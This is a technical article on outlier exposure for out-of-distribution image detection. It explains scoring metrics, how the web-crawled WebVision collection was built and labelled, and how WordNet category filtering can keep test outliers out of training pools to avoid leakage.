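# Web-Crawled Images as Outlier Training Data: WebVision, WordNet Filtering and Test-Set Leakage

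## Training a detector on example outliers, and the rule that test outliers stay unseen

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising pictures that belong to none of them. For a classifier trained to name bird species, photographs of those species are in-distribution (ID) data. A photograph of a car is OOD, and so is one of a bird species missing from the list. The classifier alone would give both of these a species name too, so a deployed system needs a detector to pass OOD inputs to a person or a safer fallback.

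For a bird classifier, cars are much easier to detect as outliers than unknown bird species. In *Mixture Outlier Exposure*, Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) built test environments around this difference, using public datasets of birds, butterflies, cars and aircraft. For the bird classifier, they withheld some species from training and used them as fine-grained OOD data, meaning outliers of the same kind as the ID classes. The butterflies, cars and aircraft served as coarse-grained OOD data, meaning outliers of a different kind.

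Showing the classifier example outliers during training can improve a detector. These examples come from an outlier pool, an auxiliary image collection that is often a large web crawl. Such a crawl may well contain the kinds of image researchers later use to test the detector. The test score then overstates how well the detector would do on new outliers, because the classifier has in effect already seen the test outliers. This is called leakage, and preventing it takes more care than the one-line assurance papers usually give.

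### Scoring a picture, and scoring the detector

The simplest detector uses the classifier's own confidence. For K classes, the classifier computes K numbers, z₁ to z_K, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), which sum to one. The largest of these is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed as a baseline score in 2017.

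Suppose the classifier has only three species as classes. For a known bird, it outputs 4, 1 and 0, which gives an MSP of 0.94. For an unknown bird that resembles the first species, it outputs 3, 1 and 0, which gives 0.84. For a car, it outputs 1, 0.5 and 0.2, which gives 0.49. A detector that flags everything below 0.8 catches the car but misses the unknown bird.

Researchers test a detector on a mixture of ID images and test outliers. Suppose 15 of 20 known birds have an MSP of 0.95, four have 0.80 and one has 0.40. Of 20 test outliers, eight have 0.85 and twelve have 0.60. A threshold just under 0.80 keeps 19 of the 20 known birds, or 95%, and detects the twelve outliers at 0.60. TNR95 is the share of OOD images detected at that threshold, here 60%, and FPR95 is the share missed, here 40%. The third common metric, AUROC, needs no threshold. It is the probability that the detector rates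 a random OOD image as more unusual than a random ID image. In this example, that holds for 348 of the 400 possible pairs, or 87%, compared with 50% by chance.

FPR95 depends on which class is treated as positive, and papers differ on this. The 40% above treats ID images as positive. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) treats outliers as positive, so its threshold must catch 95% of the outliers, and its FPR95 is the share of ID images rejected at that threshold. In the example, the threshold must rise above 0.85, where it also rejects five of the 20 known birds, so FPR95 becomes 25%. The detector and the pictures are the same, and AUROC is still 87%. Even papers with the same first author differ. The MixOE study counts ID as positive, whereas *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, counts OOD as positive.

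### What outlier exposure adds to training

Outlier exposure (OE) is the method that Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2018. It adds one term to the usual training objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\left[-\log f_y(x)\right] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{pool}}}\left[H(U; f(x'))\right]$$

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy on ID images. f_y(x) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class y, and the loss shrinks as that probability approaches one. The second term uses an image x' from the outlier pool, which needs no label. U is the uniform distribution, 1/K on every class, and H(U; f(x')) is the cross-entropy between U and the classifier's prediction, which equals the average of −log f_k(x') over the K classes. It is smallest when the classifier gives every class the same probability. With three species, the second term is 2.40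 if a pool image gets the same confident prediction as the known bird above, and 1.10 if the prediction is evenly spread. The weight λ balances the two terms; the 2018 experiments on images used 0.5.

Training a classifier to give low-confidence predictions on many varied outliers is meant to make it do the same on outliers it has never seen. Whether this works depends on the pool of training outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues found that training on ID images with added noise did not help the network detect other kinds of outliers. They also found that a classifier for the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, hardly improved when its pool was the ten-class CIFAR-10. The pool's diversity mattered more than its size. A sample of 50,000 pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge web scrape, worked almost as well as the larger sample they normally used.

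Their main result is now mainly of historical interest. Averaged over eight sets of test outliers, the FPR95 of a CIFAR-10 classifier fell from 34.9% to 9.5%, while its classification error rose only slightly, from 5.16% to 5.27%. Three of the eight sets were synthetic noise or blobs, on which FPR95 dropped below 1%. FPR95 fell much less on outliers that resembled the ID classes. It fell from 43.5% to 28.0% for the CIFAR-10 classifier with CIFAR-100 as the test outliers, and from 64.9% to 62.1% for a CIFAR-100 classifier with CIFAR-10 as the test outliers. A scene classifier tested on 69 unfamiliar scene categories did not improve (87.3% before, 87.5% after).

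The bird classifier shows the same split more starkly. On one of three divisions of the species, Zhang and colleagues found that OE raised TNR95 on coarse-grained outliers from 72.3% with plain MSP to 98.2%, but lowered it on unknown birds from 22.6% to 20.6%. They attribute this to where the images fall in the network's internal feature space. The pool images surround the region containing cars and aircraft, but many unknown birds lie close to the known species or among them, where there are no pool images.

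Mixture Outlier Exposure (MixOE) is meant to fill that gap by blending an ID image with a pool image in proportions λ and 1−λ (a different λ from the weight above). It either averages their pixels or pastes a patch of one into the other, and it sets the target to λ times the true label plus 1−λ times the uniform distribution. If there are three species and the blend is even, the target is two thirds on the right species and one sixth on each of the others. On the same division of the birds, the pasting version detected 91.0% of coarse-grained outliers and 27.7% of unknown species. The second figure is the best fine-grained result among the methods compared on that division, though it means that nearly three in four unknown birds went undetected.

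### Where outlier exposure stands in 2026

Methods that train on outliers are still compared with OE, but plain OE no longer performs close to the best. Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, reran it under the OpenOOD v1.5 protocol, which divides test outliers into near-OOD sets and generally easier far-OOD sets. Their method, AOE, replaces OE's flat target with a softened copy of the classifier's own prediction, so a school bus may stay closer to "truck" than to "cat".

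| ID classes | MSP | OE | AOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0 / 90.7 | 94.8 / 96.0 | 95.6 / 97.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3 / 77.8 | 88.3 / 81.4 | 88.3 / 86.0 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3 / 90.1 | 84.5 / 88.2 | 85.6 / 89.2 |

*AUROC in per cent, near-OOD / far-OOD, as reported by Wan and colleagues; AOE with joint training.*

OE brings a large gain on small images but almost none on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of the ImageNet photo collection, where it does worse than the unmodified baseline on far outliers. MixOE scores 82.6% on near outliers and 88.4% on far outliers there, both below the baseline, which suggests that its benefit is limited to the fine-grained settings it was designed for.

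*Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) fits one low-dimensional subspace to the features of ID images and another to those of pool images, then scores each image by which subspace reconstructs it better. On the full thousand-class ImageNet, the method's FPR95 is 36.3%, compared with 61.9% for OE and 49.5% for Mahalanobis++, a distance-based score that uses no outliers. Its advantage over Mahalanobis++ comes from near-OOD images (41.2% against 71.2%); Mahalanobis++ is slightly better on far-OOD images. These figures treat ID as positive, so they aren't comparable with the 9.5% from 2018.

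In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) trained a classifier for apple-leaf diseases and used 1,600 images as the outlier pool. With plain maximum softmax probability (MSP), the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate (FPR95) was 100% on both cars and flowers. Outlier exposure (OE) reduced it to 55.1% on cars but only to 84.7% on flowers, the outliers most like leaves.

### What "disjoint" has to mean

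All these scores are valid only if the test outliers were new to the model. Hendrycks and colleagues define the method with a training pool that is disjoint from the test outliers, and elsewhere they describe the pool as "entirely disjoint from test-time data". However, *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni, 2026) states that in the original formulation "partial overlap is explicitly permitted". The 2018 text does not support that reading, and Shah's summary contradicts it. The disagreement has little practical effect, since Lunardi and colleagues forbid overlap in their own benchmark, arguing that it would inflate AUROC and make studies impossible to compare.

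It is harder to decide what counts as overlap. The weakest requirement is that no individual image appears in both the training and test outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues met it by deleting from 80 Million Tiny Images every image that also occurs in the CIFAR datasets. This was necessary because both CIFAR datasets were drawn from Tiny Images. But the deletion doesn't prevent categories from overlapping. For example, other photographs of apples remain in the training data, and apples are a class in CIFAR-100, which served as a test set for the CIFAR-10 classifier.

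OpenOOD v1.5 sets the stricter condition that training outliers and test outliers share no category. Zhang and colleagues say they set it because categories overlapped in the benchmark's first version, which turned the task into supervised classification of known outliers. For the CIFAR classifiers, they now start from 800 ImageNet categories and remove 203 related to CIFAR with the help of WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning. They offer no pool of training outliers for the thousand-class ImageNet because they found it too hard to assemble one without overlap. One of their ImageNet test sets draws its 980 categories from the larger ImageNet-21K, so anyone who uses ImageNet-21K as a pool has to remove those categories before testing on that set.

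Test outliers can also overlap with the ID classes, which lowers the detector's score instead of inflating it. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) traced an AUROC of 32.6%, well below chance, to a document benchmark that labelled memos as OOD even though both the model's training data and the detector's reference data included memos. After Balachandran removed memos from training and refitted the model, the AUROC for memos rose to 91.1%.

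Even when the pool and the test outliers share no categories, they may come from the same source and so share a resolution, a cropping habit or a photographic style. In the CIFAR benchmarks of OpenOOD v1.5, for example, the 597 categories left in the pool are distinct from those of Tiny ImageNet, one of the near-OOD test sets, but both come from ImageNet. A network could therefore learn in part to flag pictures that look like ImageNet pictures, whatever they show. It is hard to tell from published results how much this contributes. In 2018, training a Tiny ImageNet classifier with an ImageNet pool lowered its FPR95 from 67.3% to 11.6% on other ImageNet classes, but the improvement was even larger on Places365, a separate collection of scene photographs, where FPR95 fell to 0.4%. Lunardi and colleagues avoid the problem by using different types of sensor signal for the pool and the test outliers.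 When the test outliers come from the same type as the ID data, the pool comes only from other types, and vice versa.

Tuning can also leak information about the test outliers, even when no training image does. ODIN, a 2018 method that adjusts the softmax score after training, needs no outlier pool, so its training cannot break the rule on images, categories or sources. But the ODIN paper chose the method's settings separately for each source of test outliers, a practice that Zhang and colleagues found in several other early papers and blame for overoptimistic results. Hendrycks and colleagues instead tuned λ on artificial outliers, such as noise, averaged pairs of ID images and pictures cut into shuffled tiles. OpenOOD v1.5 holds out 20 Tiny ImageNet categories for tuning its CIFAR benchmarks, which separates tuning outliers from test outliers by category but again not by source.

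The MixOE study drew its pool of outliers from WebVision, a web crawl, after a category filter had removed pictures related to the test. Some images from this pool were held out for tuning, that is, for choosing the settings. Any bird photograph that escaped the filter could therefore have ended up in the training outliers or the tuning set.

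## Choosing a web-crawled outlier pool: how WebVision was built and what it contains

Whether a bird photograph gets past a filter depends first on how the pool's makers collected and labelled their images. Researchers usually take a ready-made web collection because the web has millions of varied photographs. WebVision has more than 2.4 million training images. Their labels come from search queries, and nobody checked them against the images.

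### What a pool needs

Hendrycks and colleagues say that an outlier pool's size, realism and diversity all matter. To test diversity, they exposed a CIFAR-10 classifier to a growing number of CIFAR-100 classes. They measured AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the share of flagged images that are outliers across all thresholds. Their tests had one outlier for every five ID images, so random guessing would score about 17%. The average AUPR was 78.5% with ten classes in the pool, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50, and further classes hardly helped.

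The improvement in this experiment may not be due to variety alone. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so if the pool included them all, it grew from 5,000 to 25,000 images as it became more varied. CIFAR-100 is also one of the eight test outlier sets for this classifier, so if the average includes it, some of the improvement may be leakage.

In *DOS*, Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) sorted a pool of 300,000 small web images into six clusters of similar pictures. They trained one CIFAR-100 classifier on outliers from a single cluster and another on the same number of outliers spread over all six. The second missed far fewer test outliers. Their method, DOS, keeps the outliers varied throughout training. It clusters each batch of candidate outliers and trains on the one in each cluster that looks most like ID data. With the same pool and loss, average FPR95 (here the share of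 outliers missed) was 24.4% for DOS, 39.9% for random choice and 50.2% for a method that picks the most ID-like outliers regardless of cluster.

Pool size seems to matter less, at least beyond 50,000 images, which were nearly enough for Hendrycks and colleagues. Even their usual, larger sample was often only about 1% of 80 Million Tiny Images. Jiang and colleagues trained a classifier on ten ImageNet classes and used the other 990 as the outlier pool. When they kept only a quarter of that pool, FPR95 rose from 23.8% to 26.1% for plain OE and from 20.7% to 22.0% for DOS.

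Changing the collection had a far larger effect. For the CIFAR-100 classifier, replacing the 300,000 small images with a shrunken copy of ImageNet cut plain OE's FPR95 from 47.1% to 10.0%. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the smaller size of the first pool, but that is hard to reconcile with their own result on the quarter-size pool. Part of the improvement may come from the network learning to detect traces of resizing that the pool shares with some test images. On resized scene photographs from the LSUN test set, FPR95 fell from 45.7% to 0.0%.

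The case for real photographs is weaker than it was in 2018, when Hendrycks and colleagues tried outliers from a generative adversarial network (GAN), an early kind of image generator. With GAN images, a CIFAR-10 classifier had an FPR95 (with outliers as the positive class) of 37.3%, worse than the 32.3% for plain MSP. It fell to 11.8% once they added real photographs. Newer generators do much better. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) reports an FPR95 of 40.3% for a CIFAR-100 classifier trained with 100,000 generated outliers, against 54.3% with 300,000 real web images. AUROC was still slightly higher with the real images, at 91.3% against 90.2%.

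A pool should also contain few images of the ID classes, because OE trains the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on everything in the pool. Lei, Ji and Liu (2025), in *Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection*, mixed CIFAR-10 images into a CIFAR-100 pool for a CIFAR-10 classifier. With the largest raw output as the score, OE missed 18.0% of test outliers when the pool had no CIFAR-10 images, 22.1% when it had 5%, and 37.7% when it had 30%.

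Even a clean, varied outlier pool can make a classifier less accurate on the classes it was trained to recognize. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) compares two CIFAR-10 classifiers, one of them trained with OE on 597 ImageNet categories. OE lowered accuracy by more than 10% on pictures of the known classes that looked different from the training images. The paper attributes this to training for high uncertainty on such a diverse set of outliers.

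### How WebVision got its pictures and labels

*WebVision Database* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2017) studies how well a network can learn from web images without hand labelling. Its dataset uses the same 1,000 concepts as ImageNet's 2012 recognition challenge, to allow a direct comparison. Each concept is a WordNet synset, a set of words or phrases that share one meaning, and has a code called a WordNet ID. Every word or phrase in a synset became a separate search query, which gave 1,631 queries.

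Some words belong to two synsets. "Crane" names both a bird (n02012849) and a machine (n03126707), so a search for the bare word would mix the two. Li and colleagues changed the queries to "crane bird" for the first, and to "crane truck" and "crane tower" for the second. *WebVision Challenge*, a companion paper by Li, Wang and colleagues (2017), reports that they dropped the single word "loggerhead" from the queries for the loggerhead turtle synset because it is also the name of a bird. They published the full list of queries with the images, so anyone can look for ambiguities they missed.

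The WebVision researchers sent the queries to Flickr and Google Image Search. From Flickr they took up to 2,000 images per query and discarded any whose shorter side was under 500 pixels, which left 1.6 million. Google usually returned 600 to 1,000 images per query, for a total of 1.1 million after they removed dead links. They labeled each image with the WordNet ID of the query that returned it, so every result for "crane bird" is labeled as the bird, whatever it shows.

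Li and colleagues also saved each image's title and description, plus tags for Flickr images. The description of one Flickr photograph, found with the query "brambling" (a kind of finch), gives the bird's Latin name, the place and the date. Such text can also be used to find bird pictures that the category label misses, but it isn't fully independent of the label, since Flickr's text search presumably matched the query against the same words.

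WebVision has 2,439,574 training images, not counting those set aside for validation and testing. Of these, 1,459,125 (60%) came from Flickr and 980,449 (40%) from Google. The Google images generally show the object clearly against a clean background, while the Flickr images have more varied backgrounds and sometimes show the object small. Category sizes range from 300 images to more than 10,000, partly because a synset with more words produces more queries. A random draw from WebVision is therefore less varied than its 1,000 concepts suggest. The concepts also include many of the things that researchers later used as test outliers, such as birds, which have several categories including crane and brambling.

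### How often the labels are right

To measure the label noise, Li and colleagues took 200 random pictures from every category, 200,000 in all. For each picture, three people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, judged whether the label was correct. At least two accepted the label for about 66% of the pictures and none did for about 20%, leaving roughly 14% where only one did.

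Label accuracy varied widely between categories. For tractors, 199 of the 200 pictures had a correct label, compared with only 24 for lighters, so the 66% average is a poor guide to any particular bird or aircraft category. If 20% of the training images also had labels that no annotator would accept, nearly half a million pictures would be affected. This estimate is rough because the sample weighted every category equally, although the largest categories have more than thirty times as many images as the smallest.

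The annotators answered only yes or no, so their votes don't show what is in the mislabelled pictures. A wrongly labelled picture in the lighter category could show a cigarette packet, a lighthouse or a bird. This makes no difference to OE itself. The labels matter only when someone uses them to decide which pictures to remove.

Li and colleagues used the checked pictures to assemble a validation set and a test set, each with 50 correctly labelled images per category. Where a category had fewer than 100 correct images, they had more of its pictures checked. To find near-duplicates in the training set, they shrank every image to 128 by 128 pixels, compressed it to 500 numbers with principal component analysis, and calculated each training image's distance from every validation and test image. They then deleted the 5,000 closest training images.

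This protects only WebVision's own benchmark, because Li and colleagues compared the training images only with its validation and test sets. A photograph from a bird or aircraft dataset could still have a copy in the training set. The cut-off was also a fixed number of images rather than a distance, so if there were more than 5,000 near-duplicates, some stayed in.

WebVision also differs from ImageNet in ways unrelated to its concepts. Li and colleagues trained AlexNet separately on each dataset. The WebVision-trained network recognised 57.0% of WebVision's validation images but only 47.6% of ImageNet's, while the ImageNet-trained network recognised 56.8% of ImageNet's and 52.6% of WebVision's. Label noise probably explains part of the gap, but each network did better on the dataset it was trained on, although both had learned the same 1,000 concepts. The outlier pool and the ID images usually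 come from different datasets too, and *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) warns that a detector can overfit to the differences between those datasets.

### Other pools

For someone who has to remove test-related pictures, the main difference between the available pools is what kind of label each image has.

| Pool | Source of the pictures | Labels | Removing a category |
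|---|---|---|---|
| WebVision | Flickr and Google Image Search | WordNet ID of the query | By ID, with many wrong labels |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | Web searches for WordNet nouns | The noun searched for | By noun; withdrawn in 2020 |
| 300K random images | Subset of Tiny Images | None needed for OE | Already done for CIFAR, Places and LSUN classes |
| ImageNet and its subsets | Web, with human checking | WordNet ID | By ID, with more reliable labels |
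| Places365 | Web, with human checking | Type of scene | No object categories to remove |
| Open Images | Web, under a Creative Commons licence | Machine-generated | Needs matching to other category systems |
| YFCC-15M | Flickr | Users' titles and descriptions | By text search |

80 Million Tiny Images was the usual outlier pool for CIFAR classifiers when its makers at MIT withdrew it in mid-2020. They had collected it by searching for more than 53,000 WordNet nouns, according to Biometric Update's *MIT AI training dataset pulled down for racist sexist vulgar labels*. In a statement reproduced by The Next Web (2020), they apologised for derogatory terms among the categories and for offensive images, and blamed the automated collection. They decided against cleaning it by hand because there were too many pictures and people often struggle to recognise what a 32 by 32 pixel picture shows.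 They said it would not come back online, and asked researchers to stop using it and delete their copies. Anyone checking such a pool for test-related images by eye would face the same difficulty.

Many researchers have switched to the 300K random images, a subset of Tiny Images that Hendrycks and colleagues cleaned. According to *Open-set Label Noise Can Improve Robustness Against Inherent Label Noise* (2021), the cleaning removed images belonging to CIFAR, Places or LSUN classes and images with divisive metadata. This is stricter than the original practice of deleting only the individual pictures that occur in CIFAR. The CIFAR classes include birds, aeroplanes, cars and butterflies, the four subjects of the MixOE study. Even so, the subset would be a poor pool for telling bird species apart, since Hendrycks and colleagues found Tiny Images too low in resolution even for Tiny ImageNet's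 64-by-64 pictures. Using the subset also raises an ethical question, because the makers of Tiny Images asked everyone to delete the collection.

For larger images, Hendrycks and colleagues used ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 classes, and removed the images of the thousand-class ImageNet. ImageNet's labels are a better basis for such a removal because people checked them, but researchers still have to carry it out. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* (2024) uses all 1,281,167 training images of the thousand-class ImageNet as a pool for CIFAR classifiers. It acknowledges that some classes also occur in CIFAR, and stresses that it uses none of the labels. However, ignoring the labels leaves the overlapping images in the pool, and the experiment by Lei and colleagues suggests that they make the detector worse.

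Places365 has 1.8 million photographs in 365 scene categories. Its labels describe only the setting, so they can't be used to find the forest pictures that contain a bird. Places is also a common test set, and anyone who trains on it can no longer use it for testing. Open Images is larger, and its licence is clearer than that of most pools. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) trained on 8.9 million of its images, all under a Creative Commons licence, whereas it lists 80 Million Tiny Images as having no licence. But Li and colleagues noted in 2017 that the Open Images labels came from a non-public model and that their concepts did not match those of existing human-labelled datasets. YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million Flickr photographs, can be filtered only by the users' own text, and many people upload a bird photograph without naming the bird.

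For a bird classifier, ImageNet's version of the thousand concepts looks safer than WebVision's because a filter could rely on labels that people had checked. The ImageNet version has about half as many pictures, but the evidence on pool size suggests that this would matter little. WebVision's less tidy pictures may add useful variety, though that benefit would have to make up for a less reliable filter.

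### What researchers use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use Tiny Images despite its withdrawal. *BackMix* (2025) trains on the original pool with the CIFAR-10 images removed. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (2025) uses 300,000 random images from Tiny Images for CIFAR classifiers trained on classes of very different sizes, and ImageNet-Extra for the equivalent ImageNet classifier. Lei and colleagues say they use the cleaned 300K set because Tiny Images was withdrawn.

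Other papers take their outlier pool from ImageNet. Shen and colleagues use Tiny ImageNet when CIFAR-10 is the ID data, and a version of ImageNet-21K when the thousand-class ImageNet is. They also tried drawing both sets from ImageNet, with 100 classes as ID data and 800 others as outliers. Plain OE then missed 69.2% of test outliers, and their own method missed 63.6%. They call this setting more challenging, as expected if detectors usually benefit from differences between collections.

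WebVision is still used, mainly in fine-grained work that follows the MixOE study. Shinohara, Fukuda and Aizawa (2025), in *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained on it after removing bird, aircraft and butterfly categories. *Dual Feature Decoupling for Fine-Grained OOD Detection* (June 2026) uses the 1,948,000 images left after the MixOE study removed 491,000. Li and colleagues released the collection publicly in 2017. These papers show that research groups still have it, but not that a newcomer can still download it, since the groups may be using copies they saved years ago.

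A training run may need only a small part of the pool. The 2026 paper fine-tunes briefly, so it uses about 70,000 of the 1,948,000 images, or 3.6%. Leakage is still as common in a random sample as in the whole pool. If 1% of the pool shows birds, a random draw of 70,000 images will contain about 700 pictures of birds.

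## Removing test-related categories with WordNet

To keep birds out of the training outliers, researchers remove them from the pool before drawing from it. The pool has 2.4 million images, too many to check by hand, so they remove whole categories. WebVision has no "bird" category, but it has brambling, bald eagle, crane and dozens more, so researchers have to work out which of its thousand concepts are birds. WordNet makes this easy because it links each concept to more general ones.

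### Synsets and is-a links

The psychologist George Miller and his team at Princeton University began WordNet in the mid-1980s. Version 3.0 has about 82,000 noun synsets. The words "car", "auto" and "automobile" share the synset n02958343. "Car" also belongs to four other synsets, including those for a railway carriage and the cabin of a lift.

An is-a link joins a synset to a more general one, its parent. A brambling is a finch, a finch is an oscine (a songbird), an oscine is a passerine (a perching bird), and a passerine is a bird. A brambling therefore counts as a bird, although no link joins them directly. The chain continues from "bird" through "vertebrate" and "chordate" to "animal". All the synsets below "bird" are its descendants. Some synsets have more than one parent ("dog" is under both "canine" and "domestic animal"), so a program has to follow every path.

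The number in a WordNet ID is the synset's position in the database file, so it changes from version to version. ImageNet's IDs come from version 3.0. WebVision uses the same thousand concepts as ImageNet's 2012 challenge, so a list of IDs to remove from one also works for the other.

### The filter as an algorithm

1. List the concepts to remove. These are the ID classes and everything that will serve as a test outlier.
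2. Find the synset for each concept, and read its definition in case the word has several senses.
3. Follow the is-a links downwards from each synset and collect all its descendants.
4. Compare them with the IDs of the pool's categories, and mark every category that appears in both lists.
5. Delete all images in the marked categories before setting any aside for tuning.
6. Read through the names of the remaining categories, and decide what to do about borderline ones such as car wheels.

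In symbols, let C be the list of concepts, s(c) the synset chosen for concept c, D(s) the synset s together with all its descendants, and P the set of the pool's categories. Steps 1 to 4 then give the set of categories to remove:

$$R = P \cap \bigcup_{c \in C} D(s(c))$$

For a pool of only a thousand categories, it is simpler to search the hierarchy upwards. The program climbs from each category to the top and marks the category if it passes through a listed synset. For example, it reaches "bird" four links above "brambling", while its path from the construction crane goes through "lifting device" and never reaches "bird".

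The four concepts in the MixOE study are bird, car, butterfly and aircraft. Through is-a links alone, 79 of the thousand categories fall under them: 59 birds, ten cars, six butterflies and four aircraft (airliner, warplane, airship and balloon).

### The MixOE test environments and their filter

The MixOE study began with a different set of concepts from those four. Its first version, *Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection with Mixup Outlier Exposure* (Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues, 2021), built five test environments from datasets of birds, dogs, flowers, cars and aircraft, and used scene photographs from Places365 as the coarse-grained outliers. A filter matched to these test sets would have removed many of WebVision's thousand concepts, including 118 dog breeds. It would also have been incomplete, because no list of object categories covers everything that might appear in a forest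 or a kitchen.

The final version has four environments, for aircraft, cars, butterflies and birds, all built on the same plan as the bird one.

| Dataset | ID classes | Held-out classes | ID training images | Held-out test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGVC-Aircraft | 90 | 10 | 5,396 | 333 |
| Stanford Cars | 150 | 46 | 5,664 | 1,831 |
| Butterfly | 150 | 50 | 7,072 | 3,458 |
| North American Birds | 200 | 55 | 7,377 | 2,149 |

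*Image counts for the first of three divisions, as listed in Dual Feature Decoupling for Fine-Grained OOD Detection.*

The choice of held-out classes can greatly change the results. In the first version, Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers on random sets of ten bird species, and both accuracy and detection varied widely between sets. They therefore ranked the classes and kept as ID those that a classifier recognised most accurately and confidently. The final version instead reports results for three divisions of each dataset.

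The filter is the same whichever species are held out, because the bird environment always involves birds, aircraft, cars and butterflies. The other three environments involve the same categories, so one filtered pool works for all four environments.

Zhang and colleagues say they used WordNet IDs to remove all images of the four concepts "to avoid arguments of 'cheating'". The filter removed 491,000 of WebVision's roughly 2,439,000 training images, or 20%, and left 1,948,000. They drew the OOD images for tuning from what remained, and concluded that these images reveal "no information about the test-time OOD distribution".

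MixOE training uses only a small part of the filtered pool. It makes ten passes over the ID data and pairs each ID image with one outlier, so with 7,377 training images of birds it uses at most about 74,000 outlier images. Plain OE uses two outliers per ID image, which doubles that number. Even a much stricter filter would have left plenty of images.

The paper does not list the IDs that the filter removed. The front page of the code repository by Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues, *Towards OOD detection in fine-grained environments*, doesn't list them either, though it describes the test environments and links to trained baseline models. The repository's data preparation instructions give download locations for WebVision and its labels but don't specify which categories to drop. Anyone who wants the exact list has to look for it in the code.

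Judging by the published total, the filter probably removed more than the 79 categories that fall strictly under the four concepts. Those categories make up 8% of WebVision's concepts, but the filter removed 20% of its images, or 491,000. If all of these came from the 79 categories, they would average about 6,200 images each, compared with 2,440 across WebVision. Bird categories may be larger than average, because many bird synsets include a Latin name and each extra name meant another search. But a search returned at most about 3,000 images, so the categories would have needed an average of more than two searches each, all returning the maximum. The filter may have started from broader concepts or included related objects. If so, some of the borderline categories discussed below may already be gone from the MixOE pool.

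### The OpenOOD v1.5 outlier sets

OpenOOD v1.5 applies the same idea to ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues set aside the 200 categories in Tiny ImageNet, one of their test sets, and removed 203 of the other 800 as related to CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The remaining 597 form TIN-597, the outlier pool for both CIFAR classifiers. The classifiers can share a pool because each CIFAR dataset serves as test outliers for the other, so categories related to either dataset must be removed in both cases.

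Here, though, the count suggests a filter narrower than the strict one. CIFAR-10 has classes for birds and dogs, and CIFAR-100 has classes for snakes and lizards. ImageNet has 59 categories of birds, 118 of dogs, 17 of snakes and 11 of lizards, 205 in all. About a dozen of them are in Tiny ImageNet, which leaves about 194 among the 800. If the filter had removed all of these, only about nine of the 203 removals would be left for cars, trucks, ships, cats, frogs, spiders, beetles, turtles and every other CIFAR class, and ImageNet has many more than nine such categories.

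Some descendants of CIFAR classes therefore seem to have stayed in the pool, although Zhang and colleagues state that the pool's classes do not overlap with any test category. If the leftovers include dogs or birds, the CIFAR-100 classifier would be affected most, because its near-OOD test images include CIFAR-10's dogs and birds. The benchmark's software comes with lists of the images in each set, so this is easy to check.

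The ImageNet-200 classifier has 200 of the thousand ImageNet categories as its ID classes. Zhang and colleagues used the other 800 as the pool without any WordNet filter, so the pool can contain close relatives of the ID classes. Bramblings and house finches, for example, are training outliers, although goldfinches and juncos are ID classes. The test outliers come from other collections or from ImageNet categories outside the thousand.

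### How high in the tree to start

Filtering out cars requires deciding whether pickups count as cars. Several of the 196 classes in Stanford Cars are pickups or vans, such as the Ford F-150. In WordNet, a pickup is a kind of truck, and "truck" and "car" are separate branches under "motor vehicle". A filter that starts at "car" therefore leaves WebVision's pickup category in the pool, even if some held-out test classes are pickups. Starting at "motor vehicle" removes pickups, but it also removes fire engines, garbage trucks and mopeds, which are not in the test set.

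The other concepts could also be broader or narrower, but the choice matters less. FGVC-Aircraft contains only aeroplanes, so starting at "aircraft" unnecessarily removes two categories, airships and balloons. For butterflies, starting at "insect" would remove 27 categories instead of six. This would exclude butterfly photographs filed under other insects, but also every beetle and dragonfly in the pool.

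For aircraft, filtering cannot start lower, at the exact test classes, because WordNet's branches stop at much broader concepts such as "airliner". FGVC-Aircraft sorts its pictures by manufacturer, family and variant, for example Boeing, Boeing 747 and Boeing 747-200 (Fleischmann, Bennette and Inkawhich, 2023, *Establishing baselines and introducing TernaryMixOE for fine-grained out-of-distribution detection*). Nearly all the models in Stanford Cars are missing from WordNet too.

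Birds are different, since WordNet includes many individual species. But a filter for particular species has to remove the ancestors of each test class as well as its descendants. For example, blue jay is a class in North American Birds, and WebVision has a category called "jay". Because "jay" is an ancestor of "blue jay", the algorithm above, which collects only descendants, would keep it and every blue jay in it. The same happens with "hummingbird", which covers several North American species. Starting at "bird" avoids the problem because WebVision has no broader category.

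My preference would be a high starting point wherever the choice is doubtful, if the pool is as large as WebVision.

​ A few dozen extra categories would hardly be missed, whereas a filter that starts too low can leave thousands of test-related pictures behind.

### Words with several senses

In step 2 of the algorithm, a word like "bird" is ambiguous because it has five noun senses in WordNet, including the meat and the shuttlecock used in badminton. A program that collects the descendants of all five removes categories unrelated to the test. WordNet usually lists the most common sense first, and for the four MixOE concepts the first sense is the right one. A person can check four concepts in a minute, but checking the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 takes longer and mistakes are more likely.

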